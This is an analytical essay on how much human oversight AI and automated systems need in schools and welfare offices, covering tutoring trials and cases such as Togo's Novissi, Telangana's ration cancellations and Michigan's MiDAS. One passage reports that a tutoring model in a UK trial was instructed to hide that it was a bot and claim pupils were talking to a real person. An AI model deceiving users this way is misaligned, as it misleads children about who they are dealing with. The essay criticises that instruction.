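**Checking content** requires someone who knows the subject. The best test of this checking comes from Brazil, where human markers did not improve essay scores. However, those markers added their own feedback and did not have to approve the software's. The UK trial recorded what tutors changed, but not whether the changes helped.

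**Keeping pupils at work** may not need a subject teacher. Teachers did this job in successful programmes in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but neither trial varied how much of it they did. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) cites an earlier paper by Gurung and colleagues, "Human tutoring improves the impact of AI tutor use on learning outcomes", whose title suggests that human support helps. With so many teachers out of class, a school should find out whether a trained assistant could do this job.

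None of these trials measured whether **pupils' distress** was noticed. The UK reviewers looked for harmful messages from the model, not for signs that a pupil was being bullied. A teacher walking round a room of 30 may see that a child is upset but won't read what the child types, so the software should alert a named adult if a pupil writes that she is afraid to go home.

**Accountability to parents** was also untested in the trials. Parents or guardians gave consent in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but consent doesn't give them anyone to complain to if a program teaches their child badly. A school would also be lying to children if it removed the human tutor but kept the instructions used in the UK trial. LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot and to remind rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person, which was partly true in the trial because a tutor read every message.

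A direct test would give the same software to classes with a teacher, with an assistant, and with an adult on call in another room, then compare pupils' scores on a test taken without the software. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 1,600 pupils in each, and considerably more if whole classes are assigned together. Such a large trial would still cost less than staffing every session in a country with teachers who may not be needed. It would also reduce the risk of leaving pupils alone with software that works only when an adult is supervising.

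Until someone runs it, the supervision in this table is partly a judgement about how much harm an error would do.

| Task | Supervision it needs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Marking practice work | No check of each mark; a teacher re-marks a small random sample | Moderate: pupils in Brazil improved, but this doesn't show the marks were accurate |
| Feedback on practice work | No check of each comment; a teacher discusses some of the work with pupils | Fairly strong where a teacher is present (178 schools in Brazil); very weak where there is none |
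| Tutoring through set lessons and hints | An adult in the room, who need not know the subject; regular tests without the software | Weak to moderate: Ghana, with 11 schools |
| Tutoring by an open chatbot | Software that withholds answers; a teacher who sets the task and keeps pupils working; alerts to a named adult | Moderate that it works with a teacher (Nigeria, Sierra Leone); none on whether it works without one |
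| Choosing a pupil's level | A teacher looks at each pupil's level every few weeks and can change it | Weak: the trials tested it only as part of a tutoring program |
| Final grades and places | People re-mark work near the boundaries and a random sample of the rest; a named official answers for the results | Weak: these trials did not test it, so the case rests on the harm an error does |
| Exclusion | A person hears the pupil and decides | None from trials; the decision is rare and the harm may be lasting |

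## Deciding welfare eligibility with and without caseworkers

Mistakes in welfare are often harder to correct than a poor hint from a tutoring program. A family that wrongly loses its food ration may wait years to get it back, and it still needs food in the meantime. Welfare offices also make several kinds of decision about the same family, and a method that is good enough for one kind can do serious harm when used for another.

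### Five decisions about the same family

A welfare office has to find the people who qualify for help, check their identities, set the amount they receive, stop paying those who no longer qualify, and recover money it should not have paid. Software can do any of these tasks, but mistakes in each affect people differently.

| Decision | What the software does | Typical harm from a mistake |
|---|---|---|
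| Finding eligible people | Estimates poverty from household characteristics, phone use or satellite images | A poor family gets nothing while a better-off one gets paid |
| Verifying identity | Compares a fingerprint, face or number with a register | An entitled person cannot collect a benefit, or an impostor can |
| Setting the amount | Applies a formula to recorded or estimated income | A family gets too little, or pays too much |
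| Stopping payment | Searches other databases for cars, jobs or deaths | A family loses support it already relies on |
| Recovering debt | Compares past payments with wage or tax records | A person repays money they never owed |

Mistakes tend to do more harm towards the bottom of the table. A false demand for repayment leaves a family worse off than before, whereas being overlooked by a new programme does not.

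### Finding the poor through their phones

Togo has the best-documented case for letting software choose recipients. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people who had lost work in the Covid-19 lockdowns. Togo had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not collected data on wealth. The government therefore began with informal workers around the capital, Lomé, identifying them by the occupations listed on the voter register. People registered and received their money by phone, without meeting an official.

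For the next phase, the government wanted to reach the rural poor. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which the researchers helped to design. The programme used estimates of wealth from satellite images to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas. Interviewers then surveyed 8,915 phone users, and the researchers used the answers to train a model to predict poverty from phone company records. The programme paid the other subscribers in those cantons whom the model ranked poorest. It had enough money for 29 per cent of people there.

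The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing the same number of people. The table gives the exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29 per cent that each method would have missed.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
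| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Newly calibrated proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The phone method was the best one available for the rural programme, but it missed more than half of the poorest people. Its true error there may have been larger, because the researchers judged poverty by a proxy means test that captured only about 48 per cent of the variation in household spending. They used that test because the phone survey could not measure spending.

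In the national simulation, which used spending as the standard, the phone method did slightly worse than simply paying farm workers and much worse than a proxy means test. Frota cites Togo as a place where machine learning improved on classical proxy means tests, but this comparison showed the opposite. Aiken and colleagues warn that a proxy means test in actual use would be less accurate than their newly calibrated one. Frota also cites later Indonesian work by Wobcke and Mariyah (2023) in support of machine learning, so which method works better may depend on the data a country has.

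The model also goes out of date. When it or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments that went to the right people fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area. A ministry that wants to keep using such a model should therefore budget for regular surveys.

Most poor people missed the payments at registration, before the model was applied. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. If the model then correctly picked 47 per cent of the poor, about 14 of every 100 would have been paid. This figure is rough because some of these obstacles affect the same people, but even a perfect model would have raised it only to about 29. The model was no more likely to exclude women by mistake than men, but an audit of the model alone would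 miss that only 33 per cent of women in rural areas owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men.

Full automation still seems the right choice for Novissi. People needed the money urgently, the alternatives were worse, and nobody lost a benefit they already had. Running radio advertisements and helping people register would probably have been a better use of scarce staff than reviewing the model's scores.

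### When a fingerprint does not match

To stop dealers from claiming rations in other people's names, the Indian state of Jharkhand began requiring people to prove their identity with a fingerprint when they collected subsidised grain. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) studies these reforms using a randomised experiment and natural experiments, which compare people whom a policy happened to affect differently. It concludes that corruption fell, but that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

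The economist Jean Drèze and his colleagues dispute how the team presented the gain. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they argue that the study produced no experimental evidence that the fingerprint checks reduced leakage, the share of grain that never reaches its intended recipients. An official who cited the study as randomised proof that fingerprint checks cut corruption would therefore be overstating its results. The objection doesn't affect the finding that many entitled people lost benefits.

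A failed fingerprint match can result from a worn fingertip or a poor connection, so it is weak evidence of fraud, as is a failed face match. In CJR's *Q&A* (2023), Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch describes a single mother in Houston who could not get pandemic aid because the software failed to verify her face. A clerk could have compared her with her identity card in a minute or two. Checking failed matches is one of the least demanding tasks to keep for staff, because only the failures need attention and the work requires little training. If no clerk is available, the claimant should at least be able to use another form of proof.

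### Refusing claims without reading the file

Brazil's social security institute, INSS, uses software to decide claims for pensions and other benefits. The news site Anota Manaus reports that INSS analysed 2.2 million claims automatically in 2023, 70 per cent more than the year before. The federal audit court then checked a selection of refusals. According to Correio da Manhã (2025), 13.20 per cent of refusals by staff in 2023 broke the rules, compared with 10.94 per cent of automatic refusals between January and May 2024.

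The software did slightly better than the staff on these figures, but they cover different periods, and the software may have handled simpler claims. Anota Manaus also reports that a further 28.64 per cent of the automatic analyses contained inconsistencies that could have led to a wrong refusal. If all of them did, nearly 40 per cent of the automatic refusals were wrong.

Software can also wrongly refuse more people than staff do, even with a lower error rate among refusals, if it refuses more claims. Brazil's federal comptroller, CGU, linked the introduction of automatic analysis to a rise in the share of claims refused. If staff refused 400 of every 1,000 claims and the software refused 500, then at the audit court's error rates staff would wrongly refuse about 53 people and the software about 55. An auditor therefore needs the refusal rate as well as the error rate, and also needs a sample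 of approvals.

Many of the refusals began with the application form. Auditors at INSS examined 261 automatic refusals and found that in 110 of them (42 per cent), the claimant's answers conflicted with the attached documents or with the institute's own records. A caseworker who noticed such a conflict could phone the claimant and ask which was right. Software could send the claimant the same question and pass the case to a caseworker only if the answer didn't settle it.

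Automation has also not fully solved the staff shortage that justified it. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that a newer audit court review found INSS had only partly achieved its aims, including shorter queues. Wrong refusals may contribute, because people who appeal or reapply add to the queue.

### Charging people for income they may not have

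Kenya's Social Health Authority charges households 2.75 per cent of their income for health cover, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. It can't look up most people's income because, according to iAfrica, 83 per cent of the workforce are day labourers, hawkers, farmers and others without a salary. The authority uses a machine learning model to estimate what they earn.

The authority has a good argument for charging a percentage. In People Daily's *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*, it points out that under the old system someone earning 10,000 shillings a month could pay 500, or 5 per cent, while someone earning a million paid 1,700, or 0.17 per cent. But charging a percentage can be just as unfair if the estimate of someone's income is wrong.

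In May 2026, Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues published an investigation by Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and The Guardian. They report that consultants had warned the government that the model was essentially unfixable and would overcharge the poor and undercharge the well-off. The government launched it anyway. Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026) quotes advice to focus on "risk management in the short term" rather than on a more accurate model. Nyambura's *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (2026) reports that the authority replied within days that its method was equitable and protected low-income households.

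The pattern that the consultants warned about is common in this kind of estimate. When a formula has limited information about a household, its best guess lies closer to the average than the household's real income does. For an ordinary regression, the average estimate for people with a given income is roughly:

average estimate = mean income + R² × (real income − mean income)

R² is the share of the variation in income that the formula explains. For illustration, suppose R² is 0.48, as for the proxy means test in Togo, and mean income is 20,000 shillings a month. These figures are not estimates for Kenya's model.

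| Real monthly income | Average estimate | Correct contribution | Contribution charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15,200 | 300 | 418 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 550 | 550 |
| 60,000 | 39,200 | 1,650 | 1,078 |

The formula gets the total about right, so the authority's accounts might show nothing wrong. Yet the poorer household pays about 40 per cent too much and the richer one about 35 per cent too little. A reviewer would help only if they could find out what the household really earned.

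People also disagree about what the formula should measure. *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* (2026), a study of how Kenya identifies people too poor to pay, reports that the stakeholders consulted feared the means test would exclude people, be open to manipulation and miss local definitions of poverty. A safer default would be to charge the minimum unless there is direct evidence of a higher income. The authority would lose revenue and have to find it elsewhere, but poor families would no longer have to disprove an estimate before they could afford cover.

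### Cancelling ration cards in Telangana

In the Indian state of Telangana, officials use a system named Samagra Vedika to check whether families qualify for subsidised food. It searches up to 30 government databases for signs that a family is ineligible, such as a car or a government job. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software has to infer whether two records belong to the same person. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) reports that the system confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. By January 2024, Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, had gone without her ration for more than seven years.

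Officials in Telangana could reject the software's finding if they gave reasons and evidence, but they needed no such evidence to accept it, which made accepting it easier. After Bee traced the car to its real owner, the officials accepted that the software had made a mistake. They then refused her again, saying that her family's income was too high. The reporters found that this was untrue.

Telangana cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. Samagra Vedika can't have caused all of these cancellations, because the state introduced it only in 2016. The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown* attributes them to a search for duplicates after officials added people's Aadhaar numbers to the ration database. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* reports that India's Supreme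 Court ordered the state in April 2022 to verify all the cancelled cards in the field.

Families sent in 491,899 applications. By July 2022 officials had processed 205,734 of them and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. The government had said that the software assigned a car or house to the wrong person less than 5 per cent of the time. Pulitzer Center treats 7.5 per cent as the minimum rate of wrongful cancellation, but the applications were not a random sample. Families with a good case were probably more likely to apply, and some may have become poorer since they lost the card. But many entitled families may never have heard of the re-check, and Bee's experience suggests that officials could wrongly refuse people a second time. If 7.5 per cent held for all the applications, about 37,000 families would get their cards back, and if it held for all 1.86 million cancelled cards, about 140,000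 would.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior official in the state's IT department, says the earlier in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. This is a serious objection to bringing them back, but it doesn't explain why the state cancelled cards without notice. Winning an appeal did not always help. In November 2023 the state's High Court found another woman, Maher Bee, eligible for a card whenever the government next issued new ones. South First's *No bribes, no brokers* reports that Telangana distributed more than 560,000 new cards in 2025, ending an 11-year wait for thousands of eligible families.

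### Stopping payment before or after a check

Families in Telangana had to prove they were eligible after losing their food rations. The state could instead have kept their ration cards active until someone had checked their eligibility. This choice matters even when the software is fairly accurate.

Suppose a state has 1 million cards and its software flags 5 per cent of them, or 50,000, as ineligible. If 80 per cent of the flags are correct, the other 10,000 are mistakes. The supplier could still truthfully advertise that its software cleared about 99 per cent of eligible households. Suppose also that 30 per cent of the households flagged by mistake appeal successfully, and that a home visit always correctly establishes eligibility.

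| | Stop payment at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible households that lose their ration at first | 10,000 | 0 |
| Eligible households still excluded after appeals | 7,000 | 0 |
| Ineligible households paid during the checks | 0 | 40,000 |
| Home visits | only for appeals | 50,000 |

Checking first would take 5,000 working days at ten visits a day, or about a year for 20 officials. The state would also keep feeding ineligible households until they were checked. If the average wait were three months, they would receive 120,000 monthly rations. The 7,000 families left out after appeals would lose that many in about 17 months, and some of them, like Bee's, might be without food for much longer. Checking first is expensive in the short run, even before the state counts the cost of visits. It becomes easier to justify when mistakes last for years, and when a ration matters more to a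 hungry family than the same amount of money does to the state.

A state that cannot spare 20 officials could take a middle course and start by visiting a random sample of 400 flagged households. If 20 per cent of all flags were wrong, the sample would normally give an estimate within about 4 percentage points of that figure, and it might reveal a common cause of the errors. Suppose 12,000 flags came from loose matches between names, and half of those were wrong. If the state ignored all 12,000, 6,000 eligible families would keep their food aid without a visit, but so would 6,000 ineligible ones. About one in ten of the remaining 38,000 flags would be wrong.

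Some checks don't require a visit. According to the Pulitzer Center, an algorithm in the state of Haryana declared several thousand living people dead, and the government stopped their old-age and widows' pensions. A phone call could have settled many of these cases. Stopping payments before checking may do little harm when they are small and easy to restore, but food benefits and pensions are neither small nor easy to restore.

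A state should also ask who gains from a large number of flags. David Nolan of Amnesty International told the reporters that governments have to find enough fraud to justify the cost of such systems, which encourages them to accept more false accusations. A contract that pays the supplier for each cancelled card would make this worse. Telangana first presented its cancellations as savings, but part of that saving was food it owed to eligible families.

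### What investigators caught in Michigan

Giving notice before taking money helps only if people see the notice. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the US state of Michigan used a system named MiDAS to find fraud among people who had claimed unemployment benefit. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes how the system sent questions to an online mailbox that former claimants might have had no reason to open, allowed ten days for a reply, and then sent a letter accusing them of fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds.

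Michigan's unemployment agency handled some fraud cases entirely by computer and sent others to an investigator. The state later reviewed both groups, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives separate results for cases the claimant had not appealed.

| How the agency reached its fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
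|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The final error rate of 85 per cent is a better figure than the widely quoted 93 per cent, which Associated Press (2017) reported at an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases. Ford School (2024) still uses the earlier figure.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to, and could still owe money, but had not intended to commit fraud. A computer can find a difference between two wage records, but it needs other evidence to tell a lie from a mistake. Michigan could have used MiDAS to look for overpayments and required a person to make any accusation of fraud.

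Investigators probably prevented many false accusations, since the reversal rate in their cases was about half as high as in cases without them. But the agency did not assign cases at random, so investigators may have had cases with stronger evidence. And 44 per cent of their fraud findings were still reversed, so an investigator's approval was not reliable proof of fraud.

An interim count shows why so many errors got through. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 15 per cent of the reversals, reviewers had contacted the claimant and learned something new, which the investigator might also have learned by calling. But in 72 per cent, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a quarter, a practice that the US Department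 of Labor later disallowed.

Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other eight. Averaging her earnings over the quarter makes it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no wages. The arithmetic is correct, so an investigator would find the mistake only by questioning the method or asking her employer for weekly figures.

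If the same 72 per cent applied to all the investigators' cases, this one practice accounted for about 32 of the 44 percentage points, and the reversal rate without it would have been about 12 per cent. Its true contribution may be smaller, because the agency reversed these findings whenever an employer failed to supply weekly wages, and some of those claimants may have been working. Still, correcting the rule would probably have prevented more false findings than more careful investigators could have.

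### When the rule itself is wrong

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by spreading annual income evenly over fortnights, although the law required it to use what people had earned in each fortnight. Brookings' *AI for social protection* reports that the scheme wrongly sent debt notices totalling $900 million to more than 500,000 people. An official told to approve each notice under the same method could have found every figure correct and still approved an unlawful debt, so somebody with authority over the whole scheme had to stop it.

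Toh describes a timing error in Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The system added up a claimant's pay over a monthly assessment period. If two monthly pay packets fell in one period, it treated the claimant as having twice the income and cut the benefit sharply. A Court of Appeal ruling led to a correction for people paid monthly, but problems remained for those paid on other cycles.

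Jordan's cash programme shows how a rule can be wrong even when the data and arithmetic are right. Its formula ranks households on 57 indicators and automatically excludes any with a car less than five years old. One woman told Human Rights Watch that her family's car had "destroyed us". Families like hers may use the car mainly to fetch water and firewood, and often have no money for petrol. The formula also counts only citizens towards household size. A Jordanian woman cannot pass on her citizenship as a man can, so if she has a foreign husband and three children, the formula may count the family of five as one person. A caseworker who visited could confirm that the details about the car and citizenship were correct, but the household would still get too little.

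Toh proposes paying everyone in a broad category, such as all children or all unemployed people, instead of ranking the poor. This would remove most of the decisions that software or caseworkers get wrong, but each person would get less from the same budget. In a simulation with Novissi's rural budget of $4 million, sharing it among all 154,238 people who had registered would have given each about $26. Aiken and colleagues found that every targeting method they tested could do more good than this if the programme chose the number of recipients and the size of the payment well. But they measured good by people's spending power, so they didn't count the distress of losing a benefit or the months spent proving that one is poor. The case for universal payment is therefore stronger for a lasting benefit that families depend on than for a one-off emergency payment.

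A ministry that keeps a rule can test it before launch at little cost. A lawyer and a caseworker could write a few dozen imaginary claims with known answers. These should include claims from someone who loses a job halfway through a quarter, someone whose payday moves, and someone who shares a name with a car owner. The first of these would have revealed Michigan's mistake. The ministry should also record which version of the rule produced each decision, so that if it later finds an error, it can reopen every affected case without waiting for appeals. Michigan finished its review two years after it stopped automatic fraud findings, and according to the Ford School, the people it had accused waited nearly nine years for a $20 million settlement.

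## Reasons for human oversight beyond average accuracy

The software in Michigan, Telangana and Australia was often wrong, so those examples can't show whether an agency owes people a human decision when the software is usually right. The question is harder when the software does better without its reviewer, as in the earlier example, where the reviewer raised the error rate from 5 per cent to 5.8 per cent. In an office that decides 2,000 cases a day, keeping that reviewer would mean about 16 more wrong decisions each day. An official who keeps the reviewer anyway should have a reason they could give to the people affected.

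There are several candidates, but most of them support something other than having a person approve every case.

| Reason | Oversight it supports | Must a person approve every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Software can fail suddenly | Somebody checks a few cases every day and can stop the system | No |
| Somebody must answer for harm | A named official with power over the system, and an institution that pays for its mistakes | No |
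| People deserve individual consideration | A person with discretion hears cases that call for judgement | Only for those decisions |
| People should be able to contest a decision | Notice, reasons, and a person who can change the outcome | No, only when somebody asks |
| Poor people should not get a lesser service | The same access to a person for rich and poor | Only if richer people get it |

### Sudden failure

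An accuracy test measures how well software worked during the test, but an update, a redesigned form or a broken link to another database can change its accuracy overnight. Suppose a welfare office's software decides 2,000 claims a day and gets 2 per cent of them, or 40, wrong. A fault then raises the error rate to 40 per cent, or 800 claims a day, which is 760 more than usual. The office will have made 760 extra wrong decisions if it discovers the fault after one day, and 45,600 if it takes 60 days.

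A software fault can cause the same mistake in many cases at once, whereas caseworkers seldom all start making the same mistake together. This is a reason for human oversight even if the software is normally more accurate than the staff.

It is a reason to watch the system, though, which takes much less work than approving each claim. Suppose a caseworker decides 20 randomly chosen claims again each day, 1 per cent of the office's total, and raises the alarm if the software got four or more wrong. At the usual error rate of 2 per cent, the caseworker would raise a false alarm about once in 1,700 days. If the error rate rose to 40 per cent, there would be a 98 per cent chance of an alarm on the first day.

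This check could miss a narrower fault. If the software went wrong only for the 50 people a day who apply in a minority language, a 40 per cent error rate among them would add 19 wrong decisions daily. But the sample would include, on average, only one of these applicants every two days. The office would have to check extra cases from groups like this to find the fault quickly.

Watching also lets the first wrong decisions take effect before the office finds the fault, which approval might prevent. For debt notices and cancelled benefits, the office can easily remedy this by holding each day's decisions until somebody has checked the sample, since a day's delay does little harm. A clinic can't delay as easily if the patient has travelled a long way and may not come back.

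A person who approves every case may not notice a fault either. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine from the 1980s. When a technician quickly entered a wrong series of commands, a software error made the machine release radiation while indicating that it had not. Technicians then gave the dose again. Six accidents with massive overdoses are known, and the only sign technicians had was that patients felt pain.

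People who oversee a system need evidence that doesn't come from the system itself, such as laboratory results or calls to claimants. *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI* (Sanders, 2023) notes that before Robodebt, compliance officers in Australia contacted people whose payments looked suspicious and tried to resolve the discrepancy. Sanders, who at the time of writing ran a non-profit that helps people claim benefits, concludes that software should never replace human judgement on eligibility. The officers' work supports the narrower conclusion that overseers need independent evidence, because the officers' contact with claimants could expose a bad method.

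### Somebody to answer for the decision

When a public service harms someone, somebody should have to explain what happened, put it right and, if they were careless, face the consequences. Software can't do any of this. Brown and Yamoah add that whoever made the decision is usually held accountable. A clinician who reviews and endorses the software's output answers for it, but if nobody does, the patient may have no one to turn to. Having a person sign every decision would seem to solve this.

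But the signature may put the blame on the wrong person. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, even if the operator had little control over it.

Her examples come from outside public services. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have helped cool the reactor, and part of its core melted. Newspapers reported that human error was mainly to blame. But the operators had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipes that started the accident. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did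 not rule out charges against the driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving.

Elish picked famous accidents and studied public blame, mostly in the United States, so her work can't show how often this happens or what courts would decide. She also gives a counterexample. The Therac-25's manufacturer took the blame for the overdoses, partly because investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the accidents became public.

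Doctors who review AI output have a similar worry. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialist who examines a patient's thyroid lump and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI's result, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document and justify the decision, and could be liable if the AI turns out to be right. The paper argues that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. A nurse who has to sign for an X-ray she can't read is in a worse position, because she has no opinion of her own to defend.

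These objections apply to blaming people who have no power, but somebody still has to answer for the harm. Before an agency makes reviewers responsible, it should check that they have the information and time to find a mistake, the authority to change the decision, and protection if they disagree with the software in good faith and turn out to be wrong. If any of these is missing, responsibility belongs with the head of the agency or the supplier. Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar argument in a June 2026 article in *The Lancet*, summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026). They propose making the organisations that design and deploy medical AI liable for it, and giving communities the authority to suspend a harmful system.

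A minister who is accountable for 2,000 decisions a day may in practice answer for none of them, and a claimant can't phone the minister. The agency therefore also needs an office that must explain and correct individual decisions, with its telephone number on every letter.

### Being judged as an individual

Some people object to an automated decision even when it is correct. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) considers the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. It argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice. A statistical model is poorly suited to it because the model works by generalising from other people. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) raises a related concern about courts. Law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the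 individual, while predictive algorithms rely on patterns in the population.

If a woman applies for a disability pension and the software correctly finds that she doesn't qualify, on this view the office still owes her somebody who will listen to her reasons and could, in principle, be persuaded by them. Much of the appeal of individual consideration comes from cases in which listening would have revealed a mistake, and a good test of accuracy would already count those mistakes. Judging whether individual consideration matters for its own sake requires looking at cases like hers, where the decision was correct.

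However, caseworkers also generalise. An official with five minutes for each file relies on rules of thumb, and discretion leaves room for favouritism, as the Telangana official Jayesh Ranjan said of his state's old checks. The British judge Lord Sales (2025) raises the possibility that imaginative use of automation could make administration more responsive to individual needs. For example, a program could adjust a benefit every week for someone whose working hours keep changing, which few caseworkers would have time to do.

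To treat like cases alike, an agency has to know which cases are alike, and the data its software uses may not show this. Two applicants may each have ten years without recorded earnings, one because he lived off his savings and the other because she was caring for a disabled child. If the database doesn't hold the reason, the software treats them as the same. A caseworker can ask for the reason, although one who relies on the software's summary may not think to.

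If staff spend one minute approving each of 2,000 decisions a day, they use about 33 hours of work, enough to give 66 people a half-hour hearing. Approving every decision this way seems a poor way to honour people's claim to individual consideration, because nobody gets a hearing. It would be better to keep hearings for decisions that depend heavily on judgement, such as whether someone committed fraud, whether to exclude a pupil, or whether to waive a debt. The person who holds the hearing also needs some discretion. A caseworker in Jordan who could only confirm that a family owned a newish car could not help them.

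In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give a different reason for human judges. They think that people who judge others should be able to find themselves in the position of the person being judged, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants themselves. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this reason would hold even if machines produced better results by every measure. They say that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

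The argument that a person can show mercy depends less on accuracy than any other argument for human decisions. It also fits some public services much better than others. Mercy matters when an office decides whether to pursue a bereaved family for an old debt, but not when someone reads an X-ray.

Even for debts and benefits, the argument has two weak points. First, if role-reversibility is valuable only because it makes judges careful and restrained, other safeguards might do the same for an automated system. Second, a human caseworker may not meet the standard either, since a salaried official in the capital is unlikely ever to need a food ration. Neighbours come closer to meeting it, and in the Indonesian experiment, residents' own rankings led to far fewer complaints than the slightly more accurate formula. People may accept judgements more easily from others in their position, though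 they may also be reluctant to complain about their neighbours. A ministry that takes role-reversibility seriously should consider putting claimants on its appeal panels.

### Being able to contest a decision

Many people will care less about who makes the first decision than about whether they can challenge it. The legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban have argued for a right to contest decisions made by AI. The person affected often knows something the agency doesn't, for example that the car in the database belongs to somebody else. Even when the decision is right, a state that takes away someone's income ought to give them reasons and let them respond.

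A right to contest is also easier to specify than a right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that European law has embraced a right to a human decision and US law is moving the same way, but no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. It could mean that a person makes the first decision, signs it, or hears the appeal, and these options require very different numbers of staff. The benefit to the claimant is also unclear. Michigan later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings made by its human investigators. Some claimants might reasonably prefer a right to well-tested software.

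To contest a decision, people need to know there was one, understand the reasons for it, and reach someone who can change it. Research on how people react to automated decisions suggests there may be no single best way to explain them, so an agency should test its explanatory letters on a few claimants before using them widely.

Brown and Yamoah describe health services that lack all of this. They report that patients in tuberculosis screening programmes in Tanzania don't learn that software has analysed their X-ray, and have no formal way to ask for a person to check the result. In Ghana, mobile phone companies and health platforms offer chatbots that ask about symptoms and advise people whether to seek care. For some patients the chatbot is the main point of triage, yet they may not be able to tell from it that software is assessing them. Brown and Yamoah drew these cases from published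 sources and did not interview patients. They note that nobody has systematically studied what patients in the region understand about these systems.

Review on request respects a patient's right to question a result, but it does very little for safety. In the earlier screening example, the software sent 6,940 people home, 10 of whom had tuberculosis. If one person in 100 asked for a human reading, a doctor in another city would have about 69 images to read, which is manageable. But the 10 missed patients have no particular reason to ask, since they have just been told they are probably well. If they ask as often as everyone else, and the doctor catches 60 per cent of the mistakes, the programme would have to screen 10,000 people about 17 times to find one missed patient through a request. It would still need to test a sample of the people it sends home.

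People usually notice when their benefits stop, so review on request can correct more mistakes in a welfare office than in services where errors are harder to notice, provided that people know about it and can wait for the result. Those who can't read the letter about the decision will still lose out, which is another reason to check before stopping a payment.

### Machines for the poor and doctors for the rich

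Some critics accept that software may be better than nothing but fear that it will become the permanent service for poor people while rich people keep their doctors. In the Hindustan Times, the physician Rajiva Gupta argues that India must avoid AI-only care for those who can't afford a doctor. *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025) warns that insurers may increasingly promote cheaper AI-delivered care.

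Part of this fear concerns results, and officials can check it by comparing error rates in rich and poor districts. They should also look at what people do afterwards, because someone who can't afford a clinic may take a chatbot's reassurance as a reason to put off care or to treat themselves. A person approving each case would not notice a pattern of unequal treatment, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell that the software refuses widows more often than widowers. Pakenham-Walsh reports that Abulibdeh and colleagues make a similar point about harms to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group.

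The remaining fear is about respect. Even if automated care gave the same results, a country where only the rich can talk to a doctor would treat everyone else as less important.

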